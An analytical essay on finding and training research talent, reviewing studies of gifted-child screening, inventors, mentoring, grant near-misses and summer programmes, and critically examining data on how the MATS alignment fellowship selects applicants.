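The newly identified children qualified comfortably, at least by the district's own standard. Those who were poor or learning English had an average IQ of 124.5, about the same as similar children whom parents and teachers had already been referring. A fifth of them reached 130, the cutoff for everybody else. They scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the previously referred children on the state's reading and mathematics tests, and only 30% had parents whose main language was English. Card and Giuliano suggest that parents and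 teachers often fail to recognise ability in a child whose schoolwork is unremarkable.

Four-fifths of the newly identified children qualified under the lower cutoff, so much of the gain depended on having one. But that cutoff had existed before 2005 and was little used when testing depended on referrals. The district also still considered the views of parents and teachers at the last step. In 2006–07, 6.4% of the pupils who were poor or learning English had an IQ above their cutoff, but only 4.3% received gifted status.

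For each extra gifted child it identified, the district gave about 67 children the classroom test and about five additional children a full IQ test. It identified perhaps 570 extra children over two years. When the recession came, the district cut funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the share of pupils identified as gifted had returned to its old level, and Dynarski adds that the racial gaps were as large as ever. Parents and teachers had apparently not learned to notice the gifted children the screening found, despite several years of seeing which ones were identified.

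The study measures who got into the programme, not what became of them. Some evidence suggests that getting in helped. Schools seldom had enough gifted pupils to fill a class, so they gave the remaining places to others who had scored well on ordinary tests. Dynarski reports that the Black and Hispanic pupils in this second group made large gains in reading and mathematics. But these were not the pupils whom screening found, and nobody yet knows how many of either group will become scientists.

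### Able children who never meet an inventor

Even a perfect test at age eight would not turn the children it identified into researchers. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked the patent records of 1.2 million people to their tax returns and, for those who had attended New York City's public schools, to their test scores. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely as children from the poorer half of families to become inventors, defined as people who apply for or hold a patent.

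Ability at school explains part of this. In New York, 1.93 of every 1,000 children from the top fifth of families by income became inventors, compared with 0.52 of every 1,000 others. Bell and colleagues estimated that if the others had matched the richer children's third-grade mathematics scores, their rate would have been 0.96, which would close a little under a third of the gap. Among children with scores in the top 5%, those from the richer families were still more than twice as likely to become inventors.

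The sample has only 452 inventors among about 430,000 children, so the figures for top scorers are based on few people. Most of them were in their early thirties when the data ended. Eighth-grade scores account for about half of the gap. That may be because poorer children fall behind as they go through school, as Bell and colleagues think, or because later tests better measure what an inventor needs.

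Bell and colleagues argue that much of the remaining difference comes from exposure to people who invent things. Their best evidence is how specific the pattern is. Among people who now live in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent computing inventions, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, are especially likely to patent medical devices. Children whose parents invented amplifiers are much more likely to patent amplifiers than antennas. Girls are more likely to become inventors in areas where more women invent, but the number of male inventors there makes no difference. Inherited ability could explain why inventors' children become inventors, but it can hardly explain why they invent the same kind of device as their parents. They estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would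 raise the chance of becoming an inventor by between 17% and 50%.

"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" uses the term "lost Einsteins" for able people who never had childhood contact with inventors. If only the weaker prospects were put off, the women and people from poorer families who did become inventors should be better than average. But their patents get about as many citations as other inventors' patents, so the missing inventors probably include some who would have been very good.

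The study doesn't show that a field can recover such people with an introductory course. Exposure here means years of growing up near inventors, who may have given a child advice, skills, an internship or the idea that inventing was a job they could have. Bell and colleagues say they can't tell which of these matters, or what any particular programme would achieve.

### Letting people apply and going to look for them

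Florida's old system was open in the way most fellowships are. Any parent could ask for the test, and the rules favoured children who were poor or learning English. It still missed more than half of the children the district later found. Opening a route removes a formal barrier, but candidates must also hear about it, believe it is meant for people like them, and find the time.

The share of potential strong researchers that a programme finds is the product of the shares who hear of it, apply and are selected. Suppose a third of the people who would make strong researchers hear of a programme, half of those apply, and the programme selects 60% of those applicants. It finds 10% of the strong people. A perfect test would raise this to 17%, and reaching twice as many people would raise it to 20%, provided the programme had enough places.

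A programme that tested everyone would lose nobody at the first two steps, but it would have to persuade people who had never asked to join. If it found 60% of the strong people and a quarter of those said yes, it would recruit 15% of them. The Florida district hardly had this problem, because a gifted class is a natural next step for an eight-year-old, but a 22-year-old with a good job offer would be harder to persuade. Applying also shows interest, which a reasoning test doesn't measure.

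The number of people to test is a larger obstacle. The Florida district found one extra gifted child for every 67 it tested, and strong alignment researchers must be far rarer among students in general. If there were one in 2,000, an hour-long test would take 2,000 hours of students' time for each one found, even if it were perfectly accurate. The district also had an agreed standard for identifying gifted children, an IQ score.

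Field-builders can avoid most of the cost by looking where somebody else has already tested nearly everyone, such as Brazil's mathematics contest for public schools or a large university course in machine learning. Instead of asking the lecturer which students seem promising, a programme could ask for permission to write to everyone who scored in the top tenth on the exam. That would remove the lecturer's judgement of who looks like a researcher, the step that failed in Florida. It would still miss people like the Florida children with high IQs and ordinary marks, so a short, hard problem open to the whole class would be worth adding.

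## How much does mentoring change a research career?

Children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and one possible reason is that an adult showed them how. A fellowship offers adults similar guidance, and its value depends on whether the mentor makes beginners better researchers or picks people who would have done well anyway.

Good mentors can choose good students, so their students' success is a poor measure of their mentoring. Suppose a famous researcher picks one student from 100 applicants and an unknown one picks one from 10, both using a test with a validity of 0.5. The famous researcher's student will be about half a standard deviation more able on average, before any mentoring begins. Studies of mentoring differ mainly in how they try to correct for this difference.

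### Students matched with similar students

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of 37,157 mentors and students from 1960 to 2017. The study matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with others in the same field who had similar records up to the year of the prize, based on 11 measures that included publications, citations and number of students. Nobody knows in advance who will win a prize, so mentors with similar records should attract equally able students. If the future prizewinners' students did better, the likely reason would be something they had learned.

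They were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. When Ma and colleagues also controlled for factors such as the students' own citations and coauthors, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The standard errors imply ranges of about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes and 1.0 to 2.0 for the academy, so the effect on academy membership could be close to zero. But the controls may have removed some of the mentor's effect, since a good mentor presumably helps students write papers that other people cite.

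The future prizewinners' students got first jobs at universities of about the same rank as the comparison group did, and received fewer citations for roughly ten years before overtaking it. Ma and colleagues suggest that they had picked up skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem, and that these took time to help their careers. But a mentor who has won a prize can also nominate former students and introduce them to useful people. The result held for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, but even they could benefit from the mentor's fame once it came. Abler students may also have noticed whose work was exciting long before prize committees did, and sought out the future winners.

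Even brief contact with a leading scientist goes with later success. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, studied 22,601 scientists in four disciplines who had published for at least 20 years. Some had written a paper in their first three years with someone among the most-cited 5% of their discipline. The clearest difference was among beginners who were outside the top tenth for papers, citations and the prestige of their institution. Of those with a top coauthor, 27.2% were in the most-cited 5% themselves after 20 years, compared with 15.7% of those without. (Both figures are high because the sample leaves out everyone who quit.)

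Li and colleagues then formed nearly 4,900 pairs of beginners with similar early records, in which only one member of each pair had a top coauthor. Over 20 years, the one with the top coauthor received 18% to 37% more citations on average, depending on the discipline. But in a regression that controlled for early record, a top coauthor raised the odds of reaching the most-cited 5% by only 14% to 19%, which would turn a 25% chance into about 28%.

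Li and colleagues think contact with top scientists is the most plausible cause, but they admit that these scientists may simply attract the best beginners. In their study, as in Ma's, the apparent effect shrank substantially as the comparison became fairer. It might shrink further if researchers could control for what a mentor notices in an interview.

### Students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors within two years. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost 10 of 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study doctoral training, because which departments lost professors had nothing to do with their students' ability.

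His data cover all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' careers changed at departments that lost eminent professors with how they changed over the same years at other departments. He measured a department's quality by the average citations of its professors' papers. The table shows the estimated effect of being in a department whose quality was one standard deviation higher.

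| Outcome | All students | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, about half the average or more in every row. They are hard to attribute to selection, since the students could not have foreseen the expulsions when they chose where to study. In ten of the 18 departments that lost someone, average quality rose, because the professors who had to leave had fewer citations than those who stayed. This variation between departments helps separate the effect of losing good mathematicians from that of the general disruption.

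Waldinger measured whole departments, though, and a department also provides seminars, contacts and letters of recommendation. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) comes closest to evidence about individual mentors, reporting that the students who suffered most had had highly cited supervisors. Some of the harm may also have come from losing a supervisor at all, since few expelled professors could go on advising their students. A student known to have worked with a Jewish professor may have found it harder to get an academic post under the Nazis, however good the training. Students who gave up before finishing are missing from the data, which probably makes the estimates too low.

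### How a near-miss comparison works

Governments seldom remove mentors, but funders and schools reject people every year, and those who narrowly miss out are a good comparison group for those who narrowly succeed. Agarwal and Gaule used this idea to test whether olympiad medals help careers. Studies of early-career research grants use it too. A grant isn't mentoring, but fellowships provide money, time and a line on a CV as well as mentoring, and the grant studies help to show how much those other benefits matter.

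Suppose a panel scores 100 young scientists and can fund 15. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would confuse the effect of the grant with the ability that won it. So a researcher compares only people near the cutoff, for example those ranked 11th to 15th with those ranked 16th to 20th. Reviewers disagree so often that another panel could easily have ranked these ten people in a different order, so for them the decision is close to a coin toss. The researcher checks that the two groups had similar ages, publications and citations before the decision. If they did, the grant is the likely cause of any later difference. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, so the researcher repeats the comparison over many rounds and pools the results. If some losers find the same money elsewhere, the gap will understate the grant's effect.

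The method estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff. A grant might have a much larger or smaller effect on the person ranked first.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared applicants just above and just below the funding line for the Veni, a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. According to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, those just below the line won half as much research money over the next eight years, partly because they applied for less. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports that narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds had a 50% greater chance of being a professor by the start of 2018.

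Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada and Europe. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners later got another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of losers. Among those near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. So roughly three-quarters of the overall gap came from differences that existed before anyone got a grant. There was about a one-in-eleven chance that the remaining difference was zero or negative. A separate model using all the applicants gave firmer evidence of an effect and suggested that it came from persistence. Over five years, an average winner had a 36% chance of applying again, compared with 29% for a loser of the same quality. Reviewers didn't give previous winners higher scores.

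### Do narrow losers become better scientists?

In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed getting a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million on average, with 561 who narrowly won one. Losing raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records by more than ten percentage points. But the losers who stayed were more likely than the winners to write highly cited papers over the following years.

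These results are compatible with the Dutch ones. Bol and his colleagues compared money and jobs among everyone near the line, while Wang and colleagues compared the papers of people who stayed. A narrow loss could drive some people out and spur the others on. It is also possible that nobody improved. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each group would write a highly cited paper whether or not they got the grant.

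| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Stayed | 90 | 80 |
| Stayed and wrote a highly cited paper | 18 | 20 |
| Share of those who stayed | 20% | 25% |

In this example, winners leave for reasons unrelated to their research, such as family or a better salary, while the losers who leave are all people whose work was going less well. The remaining losers therefore look better, even though rejection hasn't improved their work. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues dropped the weakest winners from the comparison until both groups had shrunk equally. Here that would raise the winners' share only to 18 out of 80, or 22.5%, and the losers would still seem to have an advantage.

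The replication supports this explanation. Traag and colleagues found that narrow losers again had more citations among people who had reapplied after five years. The difference disappeared when they counted everyone near the line, or only people who reapplied after ten years. A referee whose review appears with the paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, pointed out that the apparent benefit of rejection seems to come from only one of the six funders.

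Narrowly losing a grant therefore probably makes people more likely to leave or stop applying, but has little effect on the quality of their work. A funder could cheaply keep some of these people by inviting those just below the line to try again, as Traag and colleagues recommend. Some people in AI safety have proposed near-miss studies of fellowships, which would need to follow everyone near the line, including those who leave the field.

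A study of British medical researchers also found that winners of early-career awards went on to raise more research income but did not, in general, publish more or receive more citations. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 people who won an award between 2006 and 2016 with 406 who reached the final stage and lost. They weighted the groups to be alike in age, earlier funding, publications and other characteristics, which is a weaker method than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff.

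For women alone, though, an award raised citations by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The women interviewed valued the protected time and mentoring that came with the award, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave while they held it. Stavropoulou and Viney think this extra support may explain why women benefited more. That is plausible, but the difference between men and women may be due to chance, and the study can't separate the effect of the mentoring from that of the money.

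### Selective schools and summer programmes

Fellowships also offer able and ambitious peers, whom people often count as a large part of a fellowship's value. In *The Elite Illusion*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak (2014) tested the effect of such peers at the public schools in Boston and New York that admit pupils by exam. Pupils just above a cutoff had much stronger classmates and a more demanding curriculum than pupils just below it. Some admitted pupils went elsewhere, so the study adjusted for the share who enrolled.

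Pupils just above the cutoffs did hardly any better in later tests than those just below, even at the most selective schools, where pupils near the cutoff are very able. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found a modest gain in English for minority applicants and a gain on the SAT for a small group who applied for ninth grade. Apart from these gains, the exam schools' excellent results seem to come from admitting strong pupils.

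The study measured test scores rather than careers, and a school might help a pupil become a scientist without raising her scores. Someone who just missed the most selective school also usually went to another good one. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that putting strong people together makes them much stronger. It is compatible with Waldinger's result, because exam schools mainly change a pupil's classmates, while the expulsions changed who taught and supervised doctoral students doing original work.

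A lottery deals with selection better than any of these methods because it makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including motivation. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, ran one for the science and engineering summer programmes that an elite American technical university offers to high-school students. The programmes lasted one week, six weeks or six months, and some were on campus and others online. Most of the students came from groups underrepresented in these fields, such as Black and Hispanic Americans. The sample was 2,084 students about to start their last year of school, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*.

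Students who won a place on one of the programmes were more likely to attend and graduate from elite colleges. The most intensive programme raised the share who earned a science or engineering degree within four years by 33%. Cohodes, Ho and colleagues found in *Residential versus Online?* (2024) that all the programmes, including the online one, raised the share who graduated within six years. These results are the strongest evidence that a short programme can change what able young people go on to do. They don't show how many became researchers, or whether those who did were better at research.

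Much of the benefit seems to have come from students attending better colleges. Cohodes and colleagues calculate that this accounts for all of the rise in graduation, but not all of the rise in science degrees. In Teachers College, Columbia University's *STEM Success in Higher Ed Strengthened with Summer Programs, Study Finds*, Cohodes describes the successful ingredient as a programme that "pushes students to apply to, and attend, elite institutions". If she is right, part of what people call mentoring is telling someone what to apply for and persuading them that they might get in. A field-builder could do that in a few conversations, without taking up months of a senior researcher's time.

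### When a mentor takes more students

A mentor's time is limited, so each extra student should leave less for the others. In Ma and colleagues' data, students did worse when their mentor had trained more people, and a mentor's later students did worse than the earlier ones. Neither pattern proves that crowding was the cause, because a mentor who takes many students probably accepts some weaker ones, and later students have had less time to win prizes.

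Waldinger found no such harm. The expulsions left many of the remaining professors with more students each, but Times Higher Education reports that this didn't explain the damage to students' careers. However, his measure counted every mathematics student in a department, and only about 8% of German mathematics students went on to a doctorate. It therefore can't show whether a professor with ten doctoral students supervises each of them worse than a professor with three.

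A mentor may do more good by taking another student, even if each student then gains less. Suppose that two students would gain 10 units each, three would gain 8 each, and four would gain 5.5 each. The totals are 20, 24 and 22, so taking three does the most good, although each of them would gain more in a group of two. Real figures would depend on the mentor and the project, and none of these studies randomly varied the number of students per mentor. A programme with many mentors could do that fairly easily.

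How much work an extra student adds also depends on what mentors spend their time on. Ma and colleagues found that the most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote a small share of their papers with them. The small share is partly arithmetic, because anyone who publishes a great deal over a long career will have written a smaller share of it with a former supervisor. The difference in topics is harder to explain away. It suggests that a mentor's time may be better spent teaching students to choose problems than closely directing their projects, and a mentor can probably teach this to more students at once.

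### Who gains most, and when?

Having good colleagues nearby seems to matter more to beginners than to established researchers. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that losing eminent colleagues did not reduce the output of professors who stayed, though the quality of their coauthors mattered a great deal. He attributes this to professors having networks outside their university, while doctoral students depend on the people around them.

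Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied almost 19,000 researchers and found that success depended more on the postdoctoral mentor than on the doctoral supervisor. Researchers did especially well when they combined the expertise of two different mentors. But postdoctoral researchers already have a record, so good mentors can choose among them more accurately, and the selection problem is probably worse than among new doctoral students.

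The summer programmes show that help at 17 can work. The article from Teachers College, Columbia University also suggests that guidance before the last year of school helps students more than support at college. The trial had no group that got the same help later, so it can't support that comparison. To test whether early mentoring does more than late mentoring, a study would have to offer similar people the same mentoring at different ages, and none of the studies here did.

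Age may matter less than how well placed someone already is. In Li and colleagues' data, a top coauthor made the largest relative difference to beginners with no special distinction. It made no detectable difference to those in the top tenth for papers, citations and institutional prestige, more than three-quarters of whom reached the most-cited 5% anyway. A fellowship that selects on such achievements may therefore give its mentors to the people who need them least. That could still be the right choice, because a small improvement in an exceptionally productive researcher can be worth more than a large improvement in an average one. Li and colleagues' measure would miss such a small improvement because it records only whether someone reached the top 5%.

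## How well can alignment programmes tell who will do good research?

MATS has about 100 mentors, and more than 2,000 people apply for each cohort, so it matters a lot whether its scores predict who will do good research. The best public evidence on this is a set of 31 analyses of MATS's records, dated 10 May 2026. The website lists no author, but MATS staff almost certainly produced them, because the data cover individual applicants and the recommendations concern MATS's next round. The technical notes refer to an instruction file for an AI coding agent, so such an agent probably did much of the work. The tables are more reliable than the prose, which contradicts them in several places.

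### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

In earlier cohorts, each mentor or group of mentors reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026, which MATS counts as cohort 10, staff reviewed everyone centrally for the first time and gave most of the reading to language models. The models ran the initial check for a bare minimum and then graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experimental research. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for their composite score:

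composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical grade is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research grade counts in full only if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors' work. It falls by 15% if the experience is in an adjacent field and by 40% if it is in a distant one, so an outstanding biologist could lose a fifth of the maximum score before a mentor saw the application.

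The people with the highest composite scores then applied to particular mentors. Some people with lower scores reached the mentors by other routes.

### Predicting the mentors' choices

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a successful applicant has a higher score than an unsuccessful one. Among the 791 finalists who reached the mentors, the composite's AUC was 0.68, give or take about 0.05. This is a better guide than its AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between the composite and whatever the mentors were looking for.

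| Composite score | Reached the mentors | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | nearly 100% | 29% |

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends automatically rejecting the bottom 30% or 40% of finalists, on the grounds that mentors almost never rank them. Its own figures don't support this. Mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2% and 28% of the finalists in the lowest five tenths, starting from the bottom. A cutoff at 30% would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked, or about a quarter.

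Many of these low scorers probably came in by the other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 118 people whom a language model recommended to a particular mentor. Mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 19% of all finalists. But mentors ranked eight of the 14 people who had failed the scoring round but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who admits people through his own trial. The composite is therefore a reasonable way to ration mentors' time, but it misses people whom someone with better information would choose.

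Mentors also look for different things in applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors in interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those in oversight and control (keeping AI systems safe even if they can't be trusted) favoured software engineering and soft skills. Any single score is therefore a compromise between these preferences. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by someone who got into the autumn 2026 round, describes applying to nine groups of mentors and being rejected by all except OpenAI's safety team.

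### Predicting how fellows perform

After a MATS cohort ends, mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how much of the variation in the average rating the application could explain. For cohort 7, it used five facts about each fellow, such as education and coding score. For cohorts 8 and 9, it added four reviewers' scores, making nine.

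The fourth column below shows how much the same number of meaningless facts would explain on average. With nine facts and 55 people, a regression will find some pattern even in random numbers. The last column shows the results after the usual adjustment for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected by chance | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
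| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

According to the accompanying text, applications explain less than 25% in every cohort. This is true of the adjusted figures, but wrong for two of the three raw ones. Predictions from applications were clearly better than chance only in cohort 8. Weights fitted to one cohort would also predict less well in the next.

A simpler test gives more consistent results. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used only the reviewers' four scores, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. These scores explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9, or about 12% in both after adjustment. That is a correlation of about 0.35, close to the average for work samples in ordinary hiring. The correlation among all applicants is probably higher, because these fellows had already passed strict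 selection.

However, people gave those scores, and language models took over the grading in summer 2026. The composite has not yet been tested in the same way, because as of May 2026 nobody had rated the summer fellows. MATS did run a much simpler version of the automated grading on old applications. This version only counted the skills that a model judged familiar, applied or expert, and it explained 5% and 6% of the variation in the two cohorts, about what chance would produce. MATS rightly calls the comparison unfair to the full system, but the composite's good AUC of 0.68 shows only that it predicts what mentors like in an application.

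MATS reports that a reference from somebody at an AI safety organisation predicted admission better than any other kind of reference, but did little to help predict mentors' ratings once other features were taken into account. A programme that relies on such references will favour people who are already known in the field.

### Is a mentor's rating a good measure of research?

Ratings are hard to predict partly because of the ratings themselves. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings in each of four cohorts. Fellows who are good at one thing may really be good at the others, but it is hard to see why technical skill should be so closely related to commitment to the mission. Psychologists would suspect a halo effect, in which mentors who like a fellow overall rate them higher on everything.

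Mentors presumably also differ in how generously they rate. If half of the variation in ratings came from the mentors rather than the fellows, a selection score with a true validity of 0.5 would show a correlation of only 0.35 with those ratings.

Other measures of performance agree only weakly with the mentors' ratings. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and separate reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated with the mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and with later publications at about zero. Planning research and carrying it out may be different skills, but no application score could predict both the plan scores and the mentors' ratings well if the two are this weakly related.

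Publications are a less subjective measure, though they take time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows would later publish. However, the samples had between 21 and 87 people, and MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to fit it. By a rough calculation, meaningless predictors would give AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9 under those conditions, so the figures, which MATS itself calls optimistic, are no evidence either way. Cohort 9 also had only about six months to publish, and 12 of its 87 fellows did.

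Mentors' average ratings of fellows have hardly changed as MATS has altered its selection. They were 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in cohorts 6 to 9, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which concludes that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the scoring does. That doesn't follow, because mentors tend to judge fellows against others they have known, so the average could stay near 7 even if every cohort were much better than the one before. To compare cohorts, somebody would have to rate work from several of them without knowing which cohort each piece came from.

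Precise rankings among the best applicants do seem to be mostly guesswork, as MATS says in one of its more cautious conclusions. If one applicant scores at the 95th percentile and another at the 85th, the higher scorer will turn out to be the better researcher about 60% of the time with a validity of 0.5, and 56% of the time with a validity of 0.35.

### The coding test that predicted admission but not performance

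In cohorts 7 to 9, applicants took a standard online programming test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared their scores with admission decisions and then with mentors' ratings. The last column gives the probable range of the true correlation, calculated from the number of fellows.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with rating | Plausible range |
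|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Good coders were more likely to get in, but among the fellows they did no better than weak coders. This held across three cohorts, and MATS considers it a robust finding and significant evidence against using the coding test in selection. However, MATS does not account for how the fellows were selected.

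Range restriction is the usual suspect in such cases, and Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, gives the standard correction for it:

R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, s is the standard deviation of their scores, S is the standard deviation among all applicants, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. In Revelle's example, the scores of all applicants vary about twice as much as those of the people admitted, and the formula raises the correlation from an observed 0.33 to an estimated 0.59.

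This correction can't show that the coding test predicts good research. If r is zero, the numerator is zero and so is R, while a negative r becomes more negative. With the spreads in Revelle's example, the correlation of −0.18 in cohort 8 would become −0.36, which would mean that programming skill makes people considerably worse at research on language models.

That is hard to believe, and the formula probably doesn't apply here. It assumes that the test alone decided who got in, as Gross and Fleischman explain in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. MATS also looked at research experience, publications and motivation, so a weak coder could get in by being excellent at something else.

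The table illustrates this with six groups of applicants, all the same size. The numbers are the ratings applicants would earn as fellows. Being a strong coder raises any applicant's rating by one point. The programme admits all the strong coders, but only those weak coders whose applications are excellent in other ways.

| | Otherwise ordinary | Otherwise good | Otherwise excellent | Average, all applicants | Average, admitted |
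|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coders | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Weak coders | 5 (rejected) | 6 (rejected) | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Strong coders would do a point better than weak ones if all applicants were admitted, but the two groups do equally well among the fellows, because every weak coder who got in had another strength that made up for it. Somebody who looked only at the fellows would wrongly conclude that coding doesn't matter.

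Huber, Cohen and Staub, in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, simulated university admissions for ten million applicants and found that this effect can distort correlations even when a university rejects only 5% of applicants. They know of no way to correct for it. They also point out that if selectors had relied on a useless test, it would show a negative correlation, because people admitted mainly for their test scores would have few other strengths. They therefore treat a correlation of zero among admitted students as evidence that a test works.

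The autumn 2026 applicant is a real example of other strengths making up for a low test score. According to the account, the applicant scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, but also had three research papers and a software internship at a well-known company.

### Should MATS drop the test?

In a very selective programme, a test that has been given the right weight should have roughly zero correlation with how well the people admitted do. Most of them have total scores a little above the cutoff. If the total weights each kind of evidence correctly, two people with the same total should do equally well, whether they got there through coding or through publications, so the coding score won't predict which of them does better. The correlation will be negative if coding counts for too much, because strong coders will then do worse than others with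 the same total, and positive if it counts for too little.

We can estimate the sizes involved roughly with a model that uses normal distributions. In the model, a programme admits the top tenth of applicants and gives coding enough weight that it predicts admission with an AUC of 0.73, the average of the three cohorts. The rest of the application is unrelated to coding and has a validity of 0.42. The correlation among fellows would then be about −0.15 if the coding test were useless, about 0.04 if its weight were justified (which in this model means a validity of 0.19), and about 0.26 if its validity were 0.4.

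Pooling the three MATS cohorts gives an estimate of −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.05. So the test was probably not a strong predictor, and MATS may have given it too much weight. But we can't tell from the data whether the test was useless or was modestly useful and weighted about right. The same result in three cohorts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same kind of selection produced all three.

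In summer 2026, MATS also sent mentors 14 people whose composite scores were too low to advance but who had scored in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, or 36%, with a plausible range from 16% to 61%. MATS concludes that this route clearly added value, since mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. But that lowest-scoring group had an average composite of 0.06, while even rejected applicants averaged 1.78, so many of the group may simply have had missing scores. Mentors ranked 19% of all finalists, and a typical group of 14 would do at least as well as the coders about one time in ten, so the coders' result is good but not remarkable. The coders also had an average composite of 2.55, slightly above the finalists' 2.46, so they had strengths besides coding. Here too, the rankings show whom mentors chose, not how good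 those people's research was.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one group of mentors in that round and gave applicants a five-hour engineering task that they designed independently of MATS's scores. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 people who completed the task, their results had a correlation of 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the composite. Either true correlation could be zero. If a null result among selected people were reason enough to reject the coding test, this one would be reason enough to reject the composite too.

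A better reason to drop the coding test is that it adds little for the time it takes. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the summer 2026 coding score to the composite raised the AUC for mentors' rankings by only 0.01. If the test took an hour and a half, as it did in autumn 2026, the 924 applicants in the cohort 9 analysis spent almost 1,400 hours on it. A test of "research taste" raised the AUC by 0.05, though that gain could also be chance. In the autumn 2026 version of that test, applicants got a fictional AI research scenario, proposed hypotheses and decided which to follow up first. This is closer to a fellow's daily work than an ordinary programming exercise is.

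MATS could settle the question cheaply by giving the test to everyone and hiding the results from reviewers and mentors. Weak coders would no longer need other strengths to make up for a low score in selection, so the correlation among fellows would be close to the true validity. About 190 fellows, or around two cohorts, would be enough to detect a validity of 0.2 four times out of five. The autumn 2026 test asked people to write evaluations of language models' output rather than solve standard programming puzzles, so the results from cohorts 7 to 9 may not apply to it.

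### Noise in judgements of beginners

Researchers who judge newcomers informally face the same problem with less information. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) argues that most negative judgements of beginners mean little. A first-round reviewer for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI is expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Interview performance depends on the time of day, nerves and whether the candidate has seen a similar problem before. Chan and another researcher both knew of a good candidate whom an employer rejected because of a clerical error and later hired.

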